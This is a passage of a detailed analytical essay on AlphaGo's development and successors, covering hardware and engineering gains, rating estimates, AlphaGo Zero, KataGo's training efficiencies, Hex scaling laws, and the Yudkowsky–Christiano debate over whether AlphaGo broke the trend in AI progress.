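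The last four versions ran on many machines at once. The first gained little from eight times as many graphics processors, possibly because it used 12 search threads instead of 40. The next two steps brought larger gains, but the gain from 176 to 280 processors was again too small to distinguish from luck. Going from 8 to 176 graphics processors added 250 points, or 56 per doubling. This is close to the 60 points per doubling of rollouts that Maddison and colleagues' results imply.

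The extra machines raised AlphaGo's rating by 250 points, about the difference between an even match against Fan Hui and an easy one. The paper gives Fan Hui a rating of 2908, so the single-machine version should have won 47% of its games against him and the distributed version 79%. Their chances of winning a five-game match would have been 45% and 94%. Koch therefore understated the gain when he wrote in Scientific American that the extra machines improved AlphaGo only "marginally".

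The same arithmetic suggests how much the value network mattered. If the version without it had also gained 250 points from extra machines, it would have reached 2666 and won about 20% of its games against Fan Hui. The methods published in 2014, run on Google's hardware, would have produced the strongest Go program in the world, but probably not one that could beat a professional in October 2015.

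However, only ten games connect the programs' ratings to Fan Hui's. AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in formal games, with an hour each plus overtime, and 3–2 in informal games at 30 seconds a move. Eight wins in ten correspond to a lead of about 240 points, and the paper reports a 232-point lead for the distributed version. With so few games, AlphaGo could have been anywhere from about level with Fan Hui to nearly 500 points stronger, and the odds above are equally uncertain.

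### The engineering

The AlphaGo paper has twenty authors. It credits eight of them with the search, twelve with the networks and four with the framework for testing playing strength, and several people appear in more than one group. By contrast, two researchers built Facebook's Darkforest. Brundage points out that David Silver and Aja Huang already knew computer Go well. Silver had been publishing on Monte Carlo search in Go since 2007. He had consulted for DeepMind before joining full time in 2013, according to a course timeline from the University of Alberta.

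The AlphaGo team put much of its work into keeping every processor busy. The policy network took 3 milliseconds to evaluate one position, long enough for a thread to play three complete rollouts. The threads therefore queued positions for the network and carried on without waiting for the results, much as in Maddison and colleagues' program. In the distributed version, one master computer stored the whole tree and sent positions to other machines, some of which ran rollouts while others ran the networks. During training, fifty graphics processors adjusted the same weights without waiting for one another, and the system discarded any correction more than 100 steps out of date.

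The team also worked on how AlphaGo used its time. In matches it searched during the opponent's turn and spent most of its time on the middle of the game. It searched for longer if the move with the most simulations did not have the best average result.

In one of the team's tests, parallel search raised AlphaGo's rating on the single machine from 2203 with one thread to 2890 with 40. That gain of 687 points is larger than either estimate for the value network. It can't be divided between compute and engineering, because a single thread leaves most of the 48 processors with little to do and parallel code is of little use on one processor. The returns diminished as threads were added, from 190 points for the first doubling to 89 for the step from 16 to 32.

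### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

Fan Hui was not among the 300 best players in the world, according to Koch. Lee Sedol studied the published games and predicted that he would win 5–0 or, on a bad day, 4–1. He lost 4–1 in March 2016 to a much stronger program than the one in those games. In a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the version that played Fan Hui has a rating of about 3,100 and the one that played Lee has a rating of about 3,700. If these ratings are right, five months of work added as many points as the value network had.

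In those months, the team increased the filters in each layer of both networks from 192 to 256 and trained the networks for longer. It also retrained the value network several times on fast games in which AlphaGo played itself using its full search, so the network learned from better play than the policy network could produce alone. Brundage reports that DeepMind also hired Fan Hui to help.

The hardware also changed. Google Cloud says AlphaGo used tensor processing units (TPUs), chips Google had designed for neural networks, to search faster and further ahead against Lee. The 48 TPUs replaced 176 graphics processors and drew about a quarter of the power. Koch's description of AlphaGo as a program on off-the-shelf processors was true of the published version, but the version that beat Lee used custom chips, as did the machine that beat Kasparov.

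The day before the match, Brundage estimated how strong the program might become through more compute alone. He extended the trend in the hardware tests from 2 seconds a move to the equivalent of about 5 minutes and arrived at a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee's level. That 150-fold increase is about seven doublings, so each would have to add about 50 points. The last step in DeepMind's tests had added 42 per doubling, and the gains were shrinking. Brundage's estimate was therefore somewhat optimistic, but it suggests that longer thinking time could have closed much of the gap with Lee without better networks.

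DeepMind did not publish a test of the new version with parts removed, so we cannot tell how many of the 600 points came from larger networks, better training games or faster chips. The paper on the Fan Hui version also has no test of AlphaGo without human games. In 2017 DeepMind showed with AlphaGo Zero that a program could do without human games, but AlphaGo Zero had a different design and better training methods. Nobody knows how much longer the 2015 team would have needed without the KGS records.

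## Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

DeepMind's tests show how strong AlphaGo was. Whether that strength should have surprised anyone depends on what a well-informed person would have expected of Go programs in 2015. The people who have argued about this most carefully disagree.

### Old parts in a new combination

A week after the match against Lee Sedol, Conn published Stuart Russell's verdict that, at a high level, nothing in AlphaGo's design was "really radically new". According to her article, work on evaluation functions and neural networks began in the 1940s, and work on reinforcement learning in the 1950s. By 1959 Arthur Samuel had used techniques of this kind in a program that learned to play checkers. Rollouts, the newest part, were at least ten years old.

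Russell thought people were surprised because they had assumed that standard search and evaluation would work less well in Go than in chess, and that a program would have to break the board into parts. He had been hoping for a program that did this, since he thought AI systems would have to deal with the real world in much the same way. But he took AlphaGo as a sign that the existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought".

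This explains the surprise of AI researchers in general better than that of Go programmers. The leading Go programs had searched the whole board in a single tree since 2007, and Coulom had written one of them, yet he expected to wait another ten years. The older techniques had also stalled at four handicap stones. The unexpected part was the strength of deep networks. Conn reported in January 2016 that Russell himself credited the win over Fan Hui to deep reinforcement learning and value networks.

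His verdict also depends on the level of detail he considered. In equally broad terms, Deep Blue contained nothing new either. Bart Selman, who considered how AlphaGo combined learning with search, told Conn in January that its methods were a more significant advance than Deep Blue's.

Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, went further than Russell. She told Conn in March that large advances might come from combining existing components in the right way, and that general AI might therefore need fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed. One success shows that this approach can work, but not how often it does, because nobody recorded the failed attempts.

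### The combinations that failed

Listing the ingredients of a success afterwards makes it look easier than it was. Every part on Conn's list had been published by 2006, so someone with the same list could have concluded that year that a program of AlphaGo's strength was close, but it took nine more years.

The literature also contained many techniques that proved unproductive or that AlphaGo did not use, such as hand-written pattern rules and Hsu's plan for storing the results of local searches. Just ten techniques allow 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations, not counting the choices of how to connect the parts and how large to make them. Even well-chosen techniques could produce a weak program. Like AlphaGo, NeuroGo learned to evaluate positions with a neural network and self-play, but it reached only about 13 kyu.

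AlphaGo's own development is better evidence, because some versions that failed combined the same kinds of components as the one that beat Fan Hui. The first value network memorised games, the self-play policy network made the search weaker, and the most accurate policy network was too slow to be useful in the search.

In Russell's defence, the papers of December 2014 had already narrowed the choice to a deep network with tree search, so betting on that combination in early 2015 did not require hindsight. But nobody had yet published a strong value network for Go, so a reader could not have allowed for its contribution in advance. In DeepMind's tests, that network accounted for at least a third of the strength that the policy and value networks together added to plain rollouts.

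### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Miles Brundage, writing the day before the match with Lee, called AlphaGo impressive but thought the usual comparisons exaggerated the progress in methods. In his view, AI has several records at any one time, including the best result from a small team with an ordinary computer and the best result from a dozen or more leading researchers with a great deal of hardware. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone sets a large team's record against a small team's.

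Brundage found no rival that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and the only one he knew to use graphics processors was Facebook's Darkforest. AlphaGo's smallest version, with one graphics processor, had a rating of 2181 against Crazy Stone's 1929, which implies it would win 81% of their games. It also had less time per move when DeepMind measured the ratings. Brundage considered this version only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, which understates its lead.

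Zen had also improved by then. Brundage writes that an experimental version briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because it now used neural networks. If that was one rank above the version DeepMind had tested, the experimental version would have been rated about 2,120, close to the smallest AlphaGo. AlphaGo with eight graphics processors was still about 770 points ahead.

AlphaGo's lead of nearly a thousand points over Darkforest is too large to put down to hardware. Darkforest, with 44 graphics processors, played at about the level of Zen and Crazy Stone, or roughly 1,900 on DeepMind's scale, while AlphaGo reached 2,890 with eight. The comparison is inexact, because AlphaGo had more ordinary processors, 48 against Darkforest's 8, and Darkforest earned its rank against people.

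Data explains little of the gap. Brundage suspected that the KGS games had helped AlphaGo, though he had not checked what its rivals used. But Facebook's team had also trained on large collections of human games.

Brundage's adjustment for effort is more convincing. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, an effort comparable to Deep Blue or to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, while most other Go programs had only one or two developers. The team's knowledge of computer Go also shaped the training. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing program for playing Atari video games to Go and got the same result.

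He also pointed out that hardware alone took AlphaGo from about 2200 to over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, with the same algorithms and faster computers, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. The size of a jump therefore depends partly on how long a problem went without a serious attempt to solve it.

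Brundage projected that longer thinking time alone would give AlphaGo a rating of about 3500 for the match. He assumed that extra hardware would keep helping as much at higher levels of play, and defended this by saying that "naive models often beat no models". He thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, partly because DeepMind was also improving the algorithms and partly because Hassabis, who had seen the internal results, seemed confident. AlphaGo won, but the match did not test the projection because the networks had also changed.

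Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. He could not say whether it was ahead of a properly adjusted trend, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the missing investment

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI safety, argued about AlphaGo in a long written exchange on how suddenly advanced AI would arrive (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky has warned for years that it could come with little notice and kill everyone. Christiano expected AI systems to become steadily more useful for years before it arrived.

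Yudkowsky used AlphaGo to argue against an inference he thought Christiano was making, that a system with 95% of a later system's technology should have most of that later system's ability. He wrote that AlphaGo added very little to existing technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Earlier programs contained nearly all of AlphaGo's parts, but none was nearly as strong.

The 95% is not a measurement, because anyone can raise it by listing more known parts. Yudkowsky's examples include multiplying matrices, which every neural network does. His conclusion still holds, because the value network would be only one item on the list but was worth about 500 points.

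Christiano replied that computer Go had jumped because so little money and effort had gone into it before. Zen, for example, was mostly one programmer's work. He wrote that such a jump happens when a large laboratory takes over from an individual programmer, and that it is worth only "a few years" of progress. He expected large jumps to be rare where many well-funded groups compete, because those groups have already found the easy improvements.

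Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only when someone tells its builders about one missing technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but said it rarely happens to the best system in a competitive field.

Yudkowsky largely accepted this account of Go but drew the opposite lesson. Companies were spending billions on better software in 2015, he wrote, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's chips was building anything like AlphaGo. New technology often comes from areas where so few people are investing that their efforts don't overlap. The money spent on the Wright brothers' aeroplane was a tiny part of all spending on transport. On this view, the total investment in a field is a poor guide to whether someone is about to spend heavily on a neglected part of it.

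Facebook could afford to build a Go program as easily as Google could, but it assigned only two researchers to Darkforest, which was not much stronger than existing programs. If investment explains AlphaGo's success, then the people working on it and what they already knew about Go mattered more than the company's wealth.

### Years ahead, on two versions of the trend

A week later, Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the argument, joined by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Christiano tried to work out how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo had been, using data published before it. In that data, Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. By his count they had reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger. That is roughly on trend, and he attributed one of those stones to extra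 computing power. The best humans were only a stone or two stronger than that version.

Yudkowsky distrusted the stone as a unit of measurement. He asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had searched after the fact for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that he meant a stone as a fixed difference in Elo rating. He used DeepMind's figure of 230 points per stone, and put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year.

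The table applies that rate to DeepMind's ratings. It uses 1,900 as the rating of the best earlier programs in both March 2012 and October 2015, because their handicap against professionals had not changed between those dates.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating | Years ahead if the trend runs from March 2012 | Years ahead if it restarts in October 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015, one machine | 2890 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
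| October 2015, many machines | 3140 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| March 2016, against Lee Sedol | About 3,700 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

The same ratings can put AlphaGo anywhere from one to nine years ahead of the trend. The lower figures include three and a half years of progress that the older programs did not make. The higher figures are calculated from those programs' actual strength, on the assumption that they would have started improving again at the old rate. Without that improvement, they would never have reached AlphaGo's level.

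AI Impacts looked for jumps of ten years or more in its study of chess ratings. By that standard AlphaGo was not a major discontinuity, although four of the six figures in the table are larger than any jump on the chess list. During the conversation, Christiano also raised his estimate of how far AlphaGo's strongest successors were ahead of schedule, from about five or six years to "probably 10".

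He said the claim that experts had expected to wait another decade should not carry much weight, because DeepMind could always find one expert with a bad forecast to cite in its publicity.

### The comparison with chess

Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he thought a graph of chess strength over time would look like. Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise a little faster at Deep Blue, level off, and jump again when DeepMind's programs began playing chess, but he had no strong opinion. Christiano pointed to the Swedish rating list, where ratings rise steadily. He saw chess as an example of what happens when many people work on a problem for a long time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of the debate, sides with Yudkowsky on Go, calling AlphaGo a truly discontinuous improvement on earlier programs, and with Christiano on chess, describing the progress of chess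 programs as gradual.

The Swedish list leaves out custom-built machines, so it cannot test Yudkowsky's guess about Deep Blue. Deep Blue was about nine years ahead of the programs on the list, which is similar to the largest figure for AlphaGo's lead. This supports Christiano's explanation, since IBM had spent far more than the makers of home chess programs. It also means the chess graph is smooth partly because it omits the most expensive project. Christiano admitted that the list could not yet show the effect of neural networks either, because its last entry dates from about when chess programs first adopted them.

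Yudkowsky did offer one prediction, which he called weak. He expected that the time programs took to go from first performing a task competently to surpassing the best humans would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano answered that in both games programs had taken decades to go from the level of a strong amateur to that of the best human.

That is about right for chess. At the average rate of 43 points a year, going from 2000, a strong club player's rating, to Kasparov's 2850 would take 20 years. But in Go, Zen reached 1 dan in 2009, and AlphaGo beat Lee seven years later. Yudkowsky was right about these two games, but two games are weak evidence of a trend.

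### Progress inside DeepMind

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, asks whether the jump in Go strength that outsiders saw also happened inside DeepMind. The answer affects how much of the jump investment can explain. If the program improved steadily as the team worked on it, outsiders saw a jump only because DeepMind rarely published. If most of the gain came in a week or two, when one idea started to work, money and staff would be only part of the explanation.

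Published results allow a rough estimate of the rate of improvement. Maddison and colleagues' program of December 2014, using tree search, was about as strong as Pachi with 100,000 rollouts a move. Pachi with 400,000 rollouts later had a rating of 1,298 in DeepMind's tournament, so the 2014 program was probably no stronger than about 1,300. AlphaGo reached 3,140 ten months later and about 3,700 five months after that. These gains average roughly 180 points a month and then 110, compared with 17 a month on Christiano's long-run trend.

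These figures look more like very fast progress than a single leap, but three measurements could easily miss a leap between December and October. The program may have gained about 500 points within weeks when the team learned how to stop the value network memorising games, which is two or three years of progress at the old rate.

### Whether an adjusted trend predicts anything

Christiano claimed that a forecaster who knew about the shift from one programmer to a large team could have predicted the result, and that "most reasonable functional forms would be roughly right", meaning formulas for how progress depends on spending. He did not give one, but here are two examples, assuming that one programmer's work adds 200 points a year and the team has 20 people. If progress is proportional to the number of people, the team gains 4,000 points a year. If it is proportional to the square root of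 that number, the team gains about 900. At those rates, the 1,240-point gain from the level of Crazy Stone and Zen to the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui would take between 4 and 17 months. That match took place ten months after Maddison and colleagues' paper.

The claim holds up reasonably well, but only for a forecaster who already trusted the long-run rate. Between 2012 and 2015 the best programs gained almost nothing, so even twenty times that gain would have been very little. The forecaster also had to believe that deep networks would restart progress in Go, and the first good evidence for that came in December 2014.

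The forecaster would also have needed to know that DeepMind would put 20 people on the problem. Brundage proposed making a separate forecast for each level of effort, data and hardware, which partly avoids this difficulty. "If a large laboratory tries, it will succeed within two years" is a real prediction, because a large laboratory might try and fail. But it gives no date until someone estimates the chance that a laboratory will try.

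Suppose a forecaster in early 2015 had put that chance at 20% a year. The chance that some laboratory had started would then reach one half after about three years. Adding two years for the work gives early 2020, which is a better forecast than ten years but still four years too late. Someone who makes the same adjustment in 2016 knows that a laboratory did start and can replace the 20% with 100%, and then AlphaGo looks as if it arrived on time.

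Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in the discussion with Christiano and colleagues. He did not remember anyone in AI announcing, a year ahead, that programs were about to beat the professionals. He said that after any event people can find a trend line that leads to it, and that "trend lines permit anything". He asked whether Christiano had predicted AlphaGo's success at the time. Christiano offered to search his old comments, and said only that he had been making the same general arguments before. The graph Christiano relied on predates AlphaGo, so nobody drew it to fit the result, but he chose it in 2021, when he already knew the outcome.

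Christiano's best reply was that Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo either. Yudkowsky agreed. Before the match with Lee, he had deferred to expert forecasters, who he recalled had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning. (Metaculus users gave it about 64%, so either his memory was wrong or he had other forecasters in mind.) Christiano argued that if neither of them had predicted AlphaGo, the case could not show that Yudkowsky's way of reasoning about the future was better than his own.

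Yudkowsky answered that he could not have named Go in advance as the trend that would break. In 2015, he said, he would have had to bet on a portfolio of trends and expect some of them to jump. Christiano said he would gladly bet on how many did, if they could agree on how to count them. If Christiano expected one trend in twenty to jump ahead by five years' worth of progress over the next decade, and Yudkowsky expected five in twenty, the count would show whose forecast was closer, whereas a jump in Go alone would have been consistent with both.

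## AlphaGo Zero, its successors and the falling cost of repeating them

In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself and beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Other groups soon repeated the work, and one needed only about a fiftieth of the computation that another had used. Their results give a rough idea of how much earlier computers were fast enough for this work, and so whether slow hardware or missing ideas had held Go programs back.

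### Learning by imitating the search

In the first AlphaGo, self-play made every move of a won game slightly more likely, the bad moves as well as the good. AlphaGo Zero instead used its own tree search to work out a better answer for each position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. **Play.** The program plays against itself. Before every move it runs 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network.
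2. **Record.** For each position, it stores the share of simulations that each move received, π, and the eventual result, z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss).
3. **Train.** Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities, p, come closer to π and its estimate of the result, v, comes closer to z.
4. **Replace.** The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and takes over if it wins more than 55%.

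A single network supplied both p and v, and the search no longer used rollouts.

The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. At first the network's outputs are random, and the only real information is who won. Positions near the end of a game are presumably the easiest to learn, because the result is almost settled. Once the network can evaluate these, the search can use those evaluations when it starts from slightly earlier positions, and learning gradually extends back toward the opening.

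Training minimises a single number, the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose there are three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search spends 70%, 20% and 10% of its simulations on them. The network also estimates v = 0.2, and the program goes on to win. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 0.887, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.802 if the network's probabilities matched the search's proportions. Gradient descent changes each move's raw score in proportion to π − p, so the first move's score rises and the other two each fall by half as much. The third term, with c = 0.0001, keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise games.

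Tesauro had credited the dice in backgammon with forcing TD-Gammon into varied positions. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero added randomness to its games. For the first 30 moves of each game, it chose moves at random, with probability proportional to the number of simulations that had tried each one. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search.

### Where the extra strength came from

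AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so at 150 moves a game, playing the games one at a time would have taken more than nine years. DeepMind must have run over a thousand games at once. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

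| Program | Date | Elo rating | Match hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| The same network without search | October 2017 | 3,055 | – |

AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. It used the new network design and training method, but it started from human games and kept the hand-written inputs and the rollouts. Master had already gained 1,119 of the 1,446 rating points that separate AlphaGo Zero from the version that beat Lee. Doing without human knowledge therefore accounts for at most 327 points, and some of those may come from longer training. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer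 scientist Satinder Singh as concluding that programs based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". The ratings support a weaker conclusion, that human games were no longer necessary.

In a separate test of network designs, the team trained four networks on the same self-play games and put each into AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing the old convolutional network with a residual one added over 600 points. In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of computing a new output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Using one network instead of two for moves and evaluation added about another 600. Together, these changes added about as much as the whole gain from the Lee version to Master.

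Silver and Hassabis wrote in DeepMind's announcement that the program became so much stronger more because of the change of algorithm than because of the simpler design. The comparison of the four network designs suggests that the network also mattered a great deal, but it can't settle the question because all four learned from games the finished program had already played. A poorer network training on its own games would have had worse games to learn from. Still, residual networks were a published technique from image recognition, so a specialist could have expected them to help in Go.

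### Two groups with the same idea

Like DeepMind, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to imitate a search that the network itself guides. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* calls the method Expert Iteration, with the search as the "expert" and the network as its "apprentice". They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They published a first version, with only a policy network, between the submission and publication of DeepMind's paper.

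On a 9×9 Hex board, adding the trained policy network to plain MCTS produced a program that won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. The network made each search take twice as long, but plain MCTS given twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original version. Starting from the same network, Expert Iteration also learned faster and more steadily than the self-play method of the first AlphaGo. The finished program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations a move. It may not have been the strongest Hex program, since a later version of MoHex was about 250 points better than the version available for testing.

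The theory behind the method was old. Ronald Howard described policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it, in a 1960 book. By 2014 Guo and colleagues had trained a network to copy the moves of MCTS in Atari games, but they never used the network in the search itself. That was the missing step, and it might have looked small to someone who had read both lines of work.

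Two discoveries within months of each other suggest that the idea was within reach by 2017. They are weaker evidence about 2014, because Anthony and colleagues borrowed from the AlphaGo paper, including its practice of taking only one position from each game. The groups were also near each other. Anthony's was at University College London, and Silver (2018) and his co-authors listed the same university alongside DeepMind in their Science paper on AlphaGo Zero's successor.

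Having the idea also took far fewer resources than showing what it could do. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as they did. They had too little computing power to train a value network on games played by the full search, so they used games played by the network alone. Their paper showed that the method worked on a small board, but not that it would beat every human at Go. Earlier work also gave reasons for doubt. Silver and colleagues note that it had led people to expect a program trained by self-play to go round in circles or forget what it had learned, but neither happened.

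### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

In December 2017 DeepMind applied nearly the same method, now called AlphaZero, to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports three matches of 100 games each.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Approximate lead in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
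| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days | 60 | 0 | 40 | 70 |

According to VentureBeat, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero's hardware did far more work on each position, so the thousandfold difference in positions does not imply an equal difference in computation. AlphaZero's lead in chess was much smaller than AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs, which fits Christiano's view that big jumps are rare in crowded fields.

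### What it cost to repeat

DeepMind did not release its programs, so other groups rebuilt them from the papers. Facebook's version, *ELF OpenGo* (2019), won all 20 of its games against top professionals. The AlphaZero paper had left several important settings ambiguous, so even with a published method, Facebook's developers still had engineering to do, working out those settings by experiment.

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela, started Leela Zero. Volunteers donated the computing time (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). Wu (2019) then presented KataGo, which he wrote while working at the trading firm Jane Street, in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. The table uses his figures.

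| Program | Processors | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 graphics processors | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers | Several years | At least 10 times KataGo's |
| KataGo | About 27 V100 graphics processors | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

(A GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. TPU-years are not directly comparable.)

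KataGo won 60% of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both used the same number of simulations, so it was slightly stronger after about a fiftieth of the training. To see why, Wu repeated the first two days of training, leaving out one technique each time, and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only a quarter of moves, so that more games finish | 1.37 |
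| Forcing some simulations of unlikely moves, then removing the useless ones from the training data | 1.25 |
| Giving the network summaries of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Hand-written Go inputs, such as ladders, and minor endgame rules | 1.55 |

Multiplied together, these come to about 9. The first four could apply to other games and account for a factor of 3.6, while the last two are specific to Go and account for 2.6. Wu suspects the true total is higher, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. The rest of the factor of 50 has no measured explanation. Some of it may come from inefficiency in ELF's run, since Leela Zero also appears to have learned with less compute than ELF.

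Several of these ideas were older than AlphaGo. Facebook's Darkforest predicted the opponent's replies in 2015, and Schraudolph and colleagues trained a network to predict ownership of the board in 1994. Predicting ownership helps because a wrong prediction about one corner identifies which part of the board the network misjudged, which a loss alone does not.

### How much earlier it could have happened

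A laboratory that knew KataGo's techniques in advance and was willing to spend what such a run cost in October 2017 could have afforded the same training on older, slower hardware. How much sooner it could have done so depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. The table assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the rate used earlier for Go, or more cautiously every 30 months. Cutting the computation needed by a factor of F is equivalent to log₂ F doublings.

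| Saving in compute | Doublings | If prices halve every 18 months | If prices halve every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (general techniques only) | 1.8 | 2.7 years, early 2015 | 4.6 years, early 2013 |
| 9 (all tested techniques) | 3.2 | 4.8 years, early 2013 | 7.9 years, late 2009 |
| 50 (whole difference from ELF) | 5.6 | 8.5 years, 2009 | 14 years, 2003 |

The middle row is probably the safest estimate, since it relies on measured techniques and agrees with the Leela Zero comparison. It puts the result five to eight years earlier, similar to the ten years that better software seems to be worth in chess. A team that wanted only to match professionals could have started earlier still, because Wu's two-day runs reached about that level with roughly a tenth of the computation of his full run.

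These dates rest on the assumptions that the budget stays the same, that thousands of older processors could have worked together as well as a few new ones, and that KataGo's savings would have been as large on the older machines. They also depend on knowledge that nobody had yet. Residual networks came from image-recognition research published around 2016, and in 2009 no published network could play Go at a reasonable level.

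Researchers also need spare computation to find good techniques. Wu tested his in ten extra runs of about two days each. If each used as many processors as the main run, the tests together used about as much computation as the main run. A team in 2009 would have had to pay for its failed experiments as well as the final successful run. Even so, the calculation suggests that by about 2013, a lack of ideas was limiting Go programs more than hardware was, at least for a company with Google's money.

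The savings may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the same compute may need to be divided differently to finish more long games of Go than to search more chess positions. More efficient training also didn't lead people to use less compute. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later versions of KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the first.

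### Training longer or thinking longer

AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, was rated nearly as high as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui using search. Better training had, in effect, replaced the search. Jones (2021) measured the rate at which training and search can replace each other in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

Jones, an independent researcher in London, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had each pair play 1,024 games. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards of this size, so he set its rating at zero. Training took about 500 hours on graphics processors, which a private person could afford.

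For each board size, he took the best rating achieved with each amount of training compute. The ratings stay flat while play is random, then rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flatten again at perfect play. On the sloping part,

rating ≈ 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × board size − 4,400.

On a 9×9 board, the rating reaches zero, meaning perfect play, when log₁₀(compute) is 8,270/510 ≈ 16.2, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations. Increasing the board size by one multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about 7. Doubling the compute adds about 154 points, which the Elo formula converts to an expected score of 71%. Jones rounds this to two wins in three. The same odds arise if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Jones credits this comparison to Christiano but treats the match as a coincidence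 until someone finds it in other games.

Fits to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and Jones saw no sudden jump in strength as compute or board size grew. This is encouraging for forecasters, but the formula gives the compute needed for perfect play. Training a perfect 9×9 Hex player took about three hours on one graphics processor. A 19×19 board is ten sizes larger, so the formula implies 3 × 7^10 hours, or nearly 100,000 years on one processor. KataGo became stronger than any human at Go on a 19×19 board in 1.4 GPU-years. Hex is a different game, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the best humans are far from perfect. To predict when a program will beat them, a forecaster needs to know how far from perfect they are, and nobody knew this for Go.

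In the second part of the study, Jones varied the size of the search during play from 1 to 512 positions. He found that a program given ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute, down to a minimum search of one position. A program that searched 450 positions a move would need only 30 after ten times the training, and two after a hundred times.

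This exchange rate shows when extra training saves compute overall. Let T be the training compute and S the compute that the program will use over all its future games. Ten times the training uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces total compute only if S is more than about 9.6 times T. A laboratory preparing for one match would therefore probably use less compute by searching longer, while a company serving millions of players would use less by training more.

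Jones had thought of test-time compute as much cheaper than training compute, so he was surprised that one could easily replace the other. His later explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them. His rate may not hold for larger games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength grew with compute at similar rates in Connect Four and Pentago, but at a different rate in Jones's Hex data. The value of longer searches also varies between programs. Doubling the number of simulations added about 200 points to the final version of *ELF OpenGo*, more than three times what AlphaGo had gained from doubling its hardware.

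### Yudkowsky and Hanson on simplicity

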